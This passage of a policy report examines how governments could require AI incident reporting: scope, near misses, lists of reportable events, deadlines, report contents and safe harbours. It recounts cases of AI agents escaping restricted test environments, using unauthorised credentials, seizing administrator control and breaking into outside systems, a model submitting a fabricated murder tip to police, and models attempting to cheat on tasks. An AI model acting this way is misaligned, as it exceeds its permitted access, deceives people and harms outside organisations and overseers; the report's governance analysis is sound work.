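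Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the opposite view, that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Several texts support this, including Recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble. It exempts a company's own model that is used purely internally, but only if this use does not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into other people's accounts arguably affects those rights.

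The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat development before and after release as one lifecycle, starting with the main training run. The code commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. These texts help more when the escaped model is a version of one the company has released or will release than when it is purely experimental.

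This dispute may soon be tested in practice. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In September, after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test, Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the EU considers its existing rules sufficient, but that legal experts question how far they extend.

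The state laws have the opposite weakness, because three of their four categories require serious harm. They do cover internal testing, since none of the categories requires the developer to have released the model. A new law could avoid both weaknesses by applying to any model above a set size, released or not, and covering specified failures even when nobody has been hurt.

### Whether to include near misses

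The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories have to describe a near miss only when they report a serious incident that seems connected to it. A company that has near misses but no serious incidents therefore does not have to report them.

The main argument for wider reporting is that harmless events can far outnumber harmful ones and can have the same causes. A system that collects only major cases misses the evidence from the rest. Nobody can yet calculate how many near misses occur for each serious AI incident, because AI has no widely adopted system for tracking them, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

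Arnold and Llerena add that a government would learn little from a duty to report only mass casualties or enormous damage, since it would hear about such events anyway. It is much less likely to hear about failures inside a developer. Companies usually use more capable models internally than the ones they sell, and sometimes run these internal models with fewer safeguards.

The most serious objection is the volume of reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that these models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a public office would receive far more reports than it could read and could miss important ones. Arnold and Llerena propose rapid reports for a small number of severe events and periodic reports for many others, which companies could combine and anonymise. This would reduce the volume, but combined figures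 can hide an unusual case that an investigator needs to see.

Reporting also costs money, and it can take engineers away from an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a brief notice first and the details after it has dealt with the problem. The state laws currently require little more than a date and a short summary, so extending them to more events need not cost much. Requiring more detailed reports would be a reason to cover fewer events.

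A duty to report what tests reveal could also discourage testing, because a company that looks less carefully will find fewer near misses. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessment, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by skipping the assessment. Those requirements would need enforcement too, which makes this a larger reform than changing a definition.

A report on an unreleased model could also reveal trade secrets, such as the model's abilities or how the company trains it. Confidentiality rules can reduce that risk, and a useful first report could describe what an agent did without explaining how the company built it.

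The vagueness of the term is harder to fix, because almost any software fault "could have" caused serious harm under some circumstances. The federal phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is narrower, but two engineers could still disagree about the same event, and the one who preferred not to report it would have a reasonable argument. Aviation and nuclear regulators avoid much of this problem by listing specific events that must be reported.

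### Lists of observable events

The US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.72 requires reactor operators to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of listed events. For example, they must report when the protection system that shuts down a running reactor activates, unless this was part of a planned test. They must also report when emergency cooling water discharges into the reactor's coolant system, or when a radioactively contaminated person is taken to an outside hospital. They do not have to decide whether any of these events made a meltdown more likely. Some entries do require judgement, such as a condition that leaves the plant's main safety barriers "seriously degraded", but most of the obvious warning signs have their own entries.

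Aviation works similarly. Under the US rule 49 CFR 830.5, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of listed incidents. These incidents include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on a taxiway. Operators must report them even if no one is hurt. The EU's list, in Implementing Regulation 2015/1018, is longer.

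Arnold and Llerena want AI reporting to cover model theft and loss of control, even when no harm results, as well as unexpected events and safety or security failures. A regulator could define much of this in terms of observable events. The table lists possible entries and matches them to what OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

| Possible reportable event | Match in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet from an environment meant to block it | Late May and 8 July, before the Hugging Face breach |
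| An agent uses credentials that nobody gave it permission to use | 26 May, in an unrelated run |
| An agent takes administrator control of a system outside its task | Discovered on 5 July |
| An agent runs commands on another organisation's system without permission | 19 June (Medicare) and 11 July (Hugging Face) |
| Model weights leave secure storage without authorisation | None known |
| A developer halts a test because of an agent's behaviour | 19 July |

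With such a list, OpenAI would have had a reportable event about six weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May could have reported it without understanding what the agents were trying to do. The leaders who treated the 5 July event as damage to software would still have had to report it, because an agent had taken administrator control. It is less certain that a public body would have understood the reports or acted in time.

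No definition of a reportable event could have produced a report of the Medicare breach in June, because OpenAI did not know about it until August. The list's entries also need limits, because agents under test may break small rules many times a day. An exemption for planned tests, like the one in the nuclear rule, could cover an agent that attacks a practice target its testers set up, but not one that reaches a real system.

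Lists of reportable events are less suited to harm that builds up gradually. A benefits system does not become discriminatory at a single moment, and the discrimination may be visible only in statistics over thousands of decisions. Such cases still require a definition based on outcomes, like the EU's.

A list can also go out of date. Reactors and aircraft change slowly, and regulators have had decades of accidents to show them what to list, but AI agents keep finding new ways around restrictions. Arnold and Llerena therefore want legislators to give an agency limited power to revise the reporting rules by adding new kinds of event and removing those that are no longer very informative. For now, the federal guidance calls for each company to set its own indicators and criteria for control incidents and near misses, so two companies could see the same behaviour and only one count it.

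## Setting up the reporting channels: who reports, to whom, by when and in what form

OpenAI reported the Medicare breach at least 29 days after its security team had recorded it. It sent the report to an inbox for tips from the public, and the report contained a mistake about stolen credentials. A public body can make each of these failures less likely by how it sets up its reporting channels.

### Who can report

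Laws on frontier AI put the duty to report on developers, because they hold most of the logs. But developers overlook incidents in their own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done in cybersecurity tests, and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across this set in August while gathering records for the evaluator METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

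Outside testers and victims can have first-hand evidence of an incident before the developer does. An outside company built the tests in which all four break-ins happened, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model. Hugging Face, as a victim, had evidence before the developer did. People also notice faults that software misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents it examined.

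Other industries collect reports from several groups for this reason. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. In an emergency-room study they cite, healthcare providers identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also identified some. It will probably be hard to reach 91% for AI incidents, because a bird strike usually leaves physical traces, while an agent's visit to a website may leave only a line in a log.

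Reports from deployers matter most where the developer cannot see how people use its model. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the developer first and then the authorities. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, since the developer of a freely downloadable model cannot see what happens on other people's machines. They also point out that half of downloaded agent tools are meant to run in unconstrained environments.

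California's emergency office already runs a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers also use it to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

A receiving body can give each group of people who report its own system, as the FAA does for aviation workers, or run one system with several forms, like MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines. The second seems better for AI. A patient or job applicant may not know which model was involved and needs a short form in plain language, while a developer can give the exact version. If both reports go into one database, staff can match them. Employees need a way to report without going through their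 employer, and legal protection when they do.

### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline can start when the event happens, when someone discovers it, or when the company concludes that it qualifies for reporting. Hoefer notes that Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police involves at least three such starting points.

On 18 July, a model that Anthropic was testing on randomly selected websites reached a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model posed as someone who might know about a case and submitted an invented tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The table shows when a report would have been due under two common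 time limits.

| Clock starts at | Date | Due under a 72-hour limit | Due under a 15-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 18 July | 21 July | 2 August |
| Discovery | 28 September | 1 October | 13 October |
| The finding that it qualifies | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit that ran from discovery but missed the 72-hour one, because the notice came nine days after discovery. The other 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The police department called the delay in both detecting and reporting unacceptable, but a deadline that runs from discovery covers only the delay in reporting.

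The visa applications followed the same pattern. Curi and colleagues report that one of the 20 dated from May and the other 19 from August. The first went unnoticed for at least three and a half months, and if someone had caught it, Anthropic could have prevented the rest.

A reporting deadline that starts at the event would push companies to monitor their agents, but they cannot report an event they don't know about. Starting it at discovery is fairer, though this favors companies that look less carefully. If the deadline starts when a company finds that the event qualifies for reporting, the company can postpone the deadline by delaying that finding. US securities regulators use this third starting point for cyber incidents, and they try to limit the problem by requiring companies to decide without unreasonable delay.

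As a compromise, the pending US rule on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure gives companies 72 hours to report from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, as SealingTech's *CIRCIA's Coming* explains. An AI law could do the same and also require every report to include the dates of the event and its discovery. Regulators could then see which developers take months to notice what their agents do, and treat slow detection as a separate failing.

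### The deadlines

The EU deadlines below for general-purpose models come from the code of practice. Those for high-risk systems come from Article 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and probably will not take effect before December 2027. New York's reporting duty starts in January 2027.

| Regime | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | The developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
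| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

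The EU reporting periods for high-risk systems are upper limits. A developer must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, or, for a death, as soon as it suspects one. Because the rule also refers to the deployer, on one reading the developer's 15 days can start when a deployer such as a hospital notices a problem, even if the hospital waits a week to mention it. That reading would be hard on developers, but it would give them a reason to require prompt reporting in their contracts.

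The deadline should depend on what the recipient can do with the report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a limit of 24 hours from discovery, so that a government agency can coordinate emergency containment. That deadline makes sense only if the agency has people who can act that night. An office that collects cases to learn from them can wait 15 days, and the report will probably be more accurate.

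The code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach looks too long for containment. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and publicly admitted its part the next day, but under the code it could have waited until 25 July to tell the AI Office. For the Medicare breach, even a slow deadline would have helped. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August, when OpenAI had the breach on record, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia.

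### A short notice, then a full account

Most established systems use a quick first report followed by a fuller one. US reactor operators telephone the regulator within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and usually send a written report within 60 days. Article 73 lets developers of high-risk AI submit an incomplete first report and complete it later. Signatories to the EU code follow their first report with updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

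An early notice would have shortened the wait in the Medicare case, but the recipient of an early notice may rely on a mistake in it. OpenAI's assurance about credentials could have meant either that staff had checked thoroughly or that they had barely started. A company should therefore state in its first notice which checks it has completed. It should also be required to correct the notice, much as the pending US cyber rule would require a supplementary report when substantial new or different information becomes available.

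### What a report contains

California requires an incident report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company can write that in an hour, but the office could receive two such reports about the same model and have no way of knowing it, because neither has to name the version or the systems affected.

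The EU code calls for much more, including the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) goes further, with 29 criteria that also cover the economic setting and the system's data and tasks. This detail would help researchers compare incidents across countries, but it would be too much for a first notice, when engineers may still be trying to shut down an agent and have no time to classify the industry it affected.

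In November 2026, CISA revised its voluntary form for reporting cybersecurity incidents to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The new form also collects details based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). If two victims select the same techniques, an analyst can search for the match. AI incident reporting has no agreed equivalent for describing what an agent did, and Matias and Zhang warn that reports will be unreliable until such standards exist.

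The Hugging Face case suggests which details are worth collecting first. The two companies confirmed the connection through stolen credentials and a server name, which are easy to record and compare. A first notice for agent incidents could be limited to:

- when the event happened, when the company discovered it, and whether it is continuing
- the model and version, including unreleased ones
- the outside organisations, accounts and network addresses involved
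- which of those organisations the company has told
- what the company has not yet checked
- a person who can answer questions at any hour.

The full report can contain the rest, including the cause.

### The federal channels in the United States

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA divides notification into three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. It offers channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Under the guidance, before an incident occurs, companies should set severity scores, rehearse their reporting, and create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. Such a channel might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their cases sooner in July.

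The guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Hoefer reports that the White House task force demands disclosure from every AI company and has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. A developer could therefore face two federal reporting channels with different scopes.

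It would help to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting, since these channels could easily mix the two. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated public body. When a company tells another laboratory about a dangerous behaviour, it shares information without giving any authority a report that the authority must deal with.

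Anthropic followed all three notification practices in its October disclosures. Its public account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), leaves out the names of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it means only the recipients of the private notices can check whether the company told everyone it should have.

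### What automated vehicles have shown

The longest-running duty to report incidents involving AI applies to cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or the more common driver-assistance systems. A crash counted if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact, so companies didn't have to decide whether their software was to blame. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day and send an update ten days after learning of them. They reported minor crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

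NHTSA's first data, published in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but this did not show that its cars were more dangerous, because many of them transmit crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA also did not know how far each company's cars had driven with the systems on, so it could not calculate crash rates. Several companies could report the same crash, which made even simple counts unreliable. AI incident reports will have the same problems if developers monitor their models to different standards and do not disclose how much people use them.

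Some reports were also false or late. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty and, in a criminal case, admitted to submitting a false report. NHTSA could establish the omission because there was video. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla for filing some reports months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection. A body that receives AI incident reports would need a way to check what companies tell it, such as the right to see logs.

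NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. They had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if property damage exceeded $1,000. These changes reduced work on cases from which the agency probably learned little, but they also make figures from before and after the change hard to compare. A regulator that expects to adjust its thresholds can partly avoid this problem by recording which criterion each report met, so that analysts can apply the new rule to old data.

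### One incident, several duties

An AI incident can also be a data breach, a cyberattack or a problem for investors, and older laws set separate reporting deadlines for each.

| Law | First report due | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours | The company becomes aware of a breach of personal data |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | 24 hours, with a fuller notice at 72 hours | The company becomes aware of a significant incident |
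| US banking rule | 36 hours | The bank determines that a serious computer incident has occurred |
| US securities rule | 4 business days | The company determines that the incident is material to investors |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), final rule pending | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | The company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred |

If an AI agent at a listed European bank copied customer records, the bank might have to tell its data protection, cybersecurity and financial authorities, and the model's developer might have to report separately to the AI Office. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes the same burden for US utilities, which can have to report a single cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A federal review in 2023 covered 52 existing or proposed requirements for reporting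 cyber incidents, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*.

CIRCIA was meant to reduce duplicate reporting. Byte Back (2026) points out, however, that the 72-hour and 24-hour limits are in the statute, so regulators cannot change them to match other rules. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* says the "report-once" arrangements will also leave some other duties in place. The final rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law. Legislators who want AI reporting to fit with existing duties would do better to let an agency set the exact deadlines.

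A single entry point for reports is easier to achieve than a single reporting rule. The company files once, and software or staff pass the relevant parts to each authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed such a portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reports under several cyber, privacy and finance laws. The company would still have to work out which laws apply and meet the shortest deadline. A portal that holds details of unfixed security weaknesses would also attract attackers.

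Forms can share many fields, such as dates, systems and contacts, but not all of them. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for harmonising cyber reports according to the public purpose they serve. Under this approach, authorities that help contain an incident could share one quick notice, and those that compile statistics or consider penalties could use the later report.

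### How reports reach the wrong desk

In the Medicare case, the sender chose the address and the label, and both made the message look like a routine tip. The same delay could have occurred even if everyone at Services Australia who handled the message had followed the normal procedure.

A form with one compulsory question, on whether an AI system has already entered or changed anything, would have distinguished the breach from an ordinary tip. The receiving body can also publish an address for urgent AI incidents, confirm receipt within hours, and oblige any public office that receives such a report by mistake to forward it the same day. If no confirmation comes, the company knows to telephone. Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police seems to have reached the right people, since they met with the company the following day.

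The EU rules can misroute reports in a different way. Developers of high-risk systems report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, so if a recruitment tool rejects applicants in 15 countries, 15 authorities may each receive a report about what looks like a local problem. Article 73 partly corrects this by requiring national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission can then see the pattern if its staff compare the notices.

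### How many people the work needs

Staffing depends less on the number of reports than on how many need investigation. Suppose reading each report takes one hour, one report in ten needs another 20 hours of questions and checks, and one in a hundred becomes a full case requiring 300 hours. The average is then 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 hours per report. If an employee has about 1,500 working hours a year after leave and training, 1,000 reports a year require four people. If five reports in a hundred became full cases, the average would rise to 18 hours and the office would need 12 people.

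Deadlines measured in hours require someone to be on duty at all times. That takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about six employees, even if no reports arrive. A small country or a US state could reasonably share the duty desk with an existing cybersecurity centre. California has done something similar by placing its AI reporting page under its Cybersecurity Integration Center.

Reports are also likely to arrive in bursts. After the Hugging Face breach, other developers checked their records and quickly found similar incidents, so an office staffed for an average week would have fallen behind when speed mattered. Automated detection could make the bursts much larger. The first stage of Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which the company did with its own model. Reading them at one minute each would take about 100 people a year. A public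 body therefore has to leave the first filtering to developers and inspect samples of what they discard.

So far, there is little experience with frontier AI on which to base these estimates. On 1 January 2027, California's emergency office is due to give the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The annual report may provide a first official count.

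## Getting candid reports: protection, confidentiality and penalties

A candid report of an AI incident can serve as evidence against the company that sends it. A full account of the Hugging Face breach, filed in July 2026, would have included the fact that OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. That detail could have taught other developers to keep their own tests offline for longer, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also have used it to argue that OpenAI had ignored a warning.

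The most useful details about an incident are often the most sensitive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The reasoning can help explain how an attacker's planted instructions took effect, but public incident databases usually lack it because they depend on voluntary submissions. Lawmakers can make such details safer to report, penalize failure to report them, or do both.

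### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

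The FAA set up its voluntary reporting programme in 1975, and NASA, as the neutral recipient, began taking in the reports on 15 April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else may report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* set out what happens next:

1. The person fills in a form, online or on paper. One strip of it holds their name and contact details.
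2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, with the names left in.
3. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. Analysts group reports about the same event and may telephone the sender with questions.
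5. NASA deletes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip to the sender as a receipt and keeps no copy.
6. Reports chosen for fuller analysis enter a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA adds two protections. Except for crimes and accidents, it will not use a report, or anything derived from one, to punish anybody. If it learns of the violation from another source, it can still take action, but the pilot can then produce the receipt. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

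- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

"Inadvertent" is a stricter test than "not deliberate". Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's note, describes a case in which the NTSB accepted that a pilot had not acted deliberately but still upheld a finding that the conduct was not inadvertent.

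NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, but cannot order anyone to act on them. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

### Just culture in European aviation

EU aviation law also protects people who make mandatory reports. Regulation 376/2014 follows the "just culture" principle that employers and authorities should not punish front-line staff for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but should not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations.

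Article 16 turns this into rules. *Protection of the information source*, the version the UK kept after leaving the EU, bars the aviation regulator from starting proceedings over an inadvertent infringement that it knows about only from a report. Employers may not penalise staff for what they reported. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Criminal law still applies.

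These rules have been hard to implement. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) found that 11 member states had failed to name a body responsible for enforcing the protections. It also found that colleagues in small organisations could work out who was involved from the circumstances, even with the names removed.

Frontier AI companies face a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Removing names from a report could hide one engineer among thousands, but a detailed account of an unusual failure would often still identify the laboratory.

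### What AI law offers

California's law on frontier models exempts reports from public-records requests, according to CalMatters, a news outlet that covers the state. The legislature and the governor can see the reports, sometimes with trade secrets removed. The state's annual summary will not identify the models involved.

The law also protects employees who blow the whistle, but only if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who ran the agents in a test might not qualify. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, so protection does not depend on having a safety job.

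California can fine a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. Each fine is therefore less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither law promises a company lower penalties for reporting promptly. A law could at least specify that a report is not an admission of fault, but the facts in the report would still be available to a regulator or plaintiff. Such a provision would mainly reassure a company that was unsure whether an event qualified as reportable.

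Stronger protection matters most for events that no law clearly requires companies to report. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, so the state could not have fined a company for failing to report it. Bastians and Herbosch, who want stronger incentives for voluntary reports in the EU, note that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach.

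### Industry schemes for sharing reports

AI companies have started to exchange safety information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The first signatories were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but gives no figures or examples.

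The Forum argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report it to government, because companies would then share less. It also considers voluntary sharing generally better suited to near misses. This approach could help engineers speak freely, but it would also let a developer discuss a near miss with its main competitors without telling any public body.

A broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), was still a proposal in August 2026. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting for an alliance of more than 120 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes confidential reporting of security incidents and near misses that would leave existing legal duties unchanged. Axios' *Tech companies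 propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to preserve detailed records of what went wrong. Under the proposed deadlines, they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, four business days to tell the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

A newsletter from TinyFish compares SAFE with the aviation system and finds that SAFE lacks important parts of it. The alliance itself would receive the reports, it had no working process yet for removing identifying details, and companies that disclosed incidents would have no formal protection from penalties. A private alliance cannot provide that protection, because only a government can promise not to enforce its own rules.

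### Whether protection produces more reports

A safe harbour would limit penalties for companies that report promptly and honestly. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements for frontier AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal. A summary of the paper by the think tank IAPS describes rules that would shield companies from legal liability arising from their participation.

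The case for a safe harbour assumes that companies don't report incidents because they fear legal consequences, and that they would report more if they were protected. There is reasonable evidence of the fear. Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits.

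The evidence that protection changes behaviour is weaker. The survey did not test whether physicians acted on their stated intentions. NASA receives far more reports than it did at first, but the FAA has offered its waiver from the start, so the waiver alone cannot explain the growth. In the EU, the number of reports added to the central aviation database each year rose by about 45% between 2015, when Regulation 376/2014 took effect, and 2019. But the regulation also required more organisations to run reporting systems, and the Commission did not separate the two effects.

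Confidentiality may also not be enough to keep companies taking part. Few American railway companies joined NASA's rail reporting system, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

### Pilots and companies

A pilot who reports a mistake mainly risks losing their certificate and job. An AI developer risks a fine, but also lawsuits, lost customers and exposed trade secrets, and those risks remain even if the regulator waives the fine. Waiving California's $1 million fine would probably do little to make developers more candid. A waiver would do more in the EU, and a law that kept reports out of civil lawsuits could do even more.

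The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer precedent. Under the terms in FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), the agency takes no action against an airline that discloses its own violation, provided that the airline:

- tells the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the FAA learns of it in another way
- did not act recklessly or intentionally, and remains qualified to operate
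- stops the violation immediately
- agrees to a lasting fix and later checks that it worked.

If a disclosure fails these tests, the FAA can use all of it as evidence. Even so, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014) reports that 98% of large US airlines had used the programme since 2008. But FAA inspectors visit airlines regularly and may find a violation that an airline hasn't disclosed. AI developers face no comparable inspections, so the same offer would probably attract fewer disclosures from them.

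Few of the 2026 disclosures would have met the 24-hour limit, even if notifying the affected organisation counted. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but a regulator would still have had to decide whether resuming the tests on 7 July was reckless.

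Companies also depend on what their own staff tell them. A confidential channel for engineers, modelled on NASA's, could have let an OpenAI team report the warning signs it saw in late May without going through its managers. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily to AI, partly because AI developers compete intensely and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

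### Whether a safe harbour shields negligence

Both the American and the European rules exclude serious misconduct, but a regulator can apply the exclusions too leniently. In 2008 the Inspector General found that the FAA had let Southwest Airlines repeatedly disclose violations of mandatory safety directives without making sure the airline had solved the underlying problems.

The 2014 audit found that some of the weaknesses remained. Inspectors had recorded no details of any follow-up for 77 of the 110 disclosures it sampled from ten airlines. One inspector accepted three reports of flights with too few cabin crew before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. The FAA's current terms require airlines to analyse root causes and require its inspectors to check whether a violation with the same cause has come up before.

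These failures are a reason to make protection conditional on a verified repair. An AI developer could receive provisional protection when it reports an incident, and lose that protection if it misses the agreed date for a fix or the same failure recurs. The regulator would need enough staff to verify repairs, or the safe harbour would reward companies that had only filed paperwork.

The Institute for Security and Technology rejects a blanket safe harbour and treats liability for severe harm as the backstop for developers' other duties. This is a strong argument against immunity for a company whose model has killed someone, but a much weaker one against protecting a report of an escape that hurt nobody, because no victim would lose a claim.

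Companies look for gaps in reporting rules. Wei and Heim cite a study of US data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key, and consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. A vague safe harbour would encourage similar tactics.

### What confidentiality costs victims and researchers

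Secrecy can keep people from learning that an AI system harmed them. It can also keep researchers from checking a company's account or noticing that two laboratories had the same failure. California's anonymized annual summary will help only a little.

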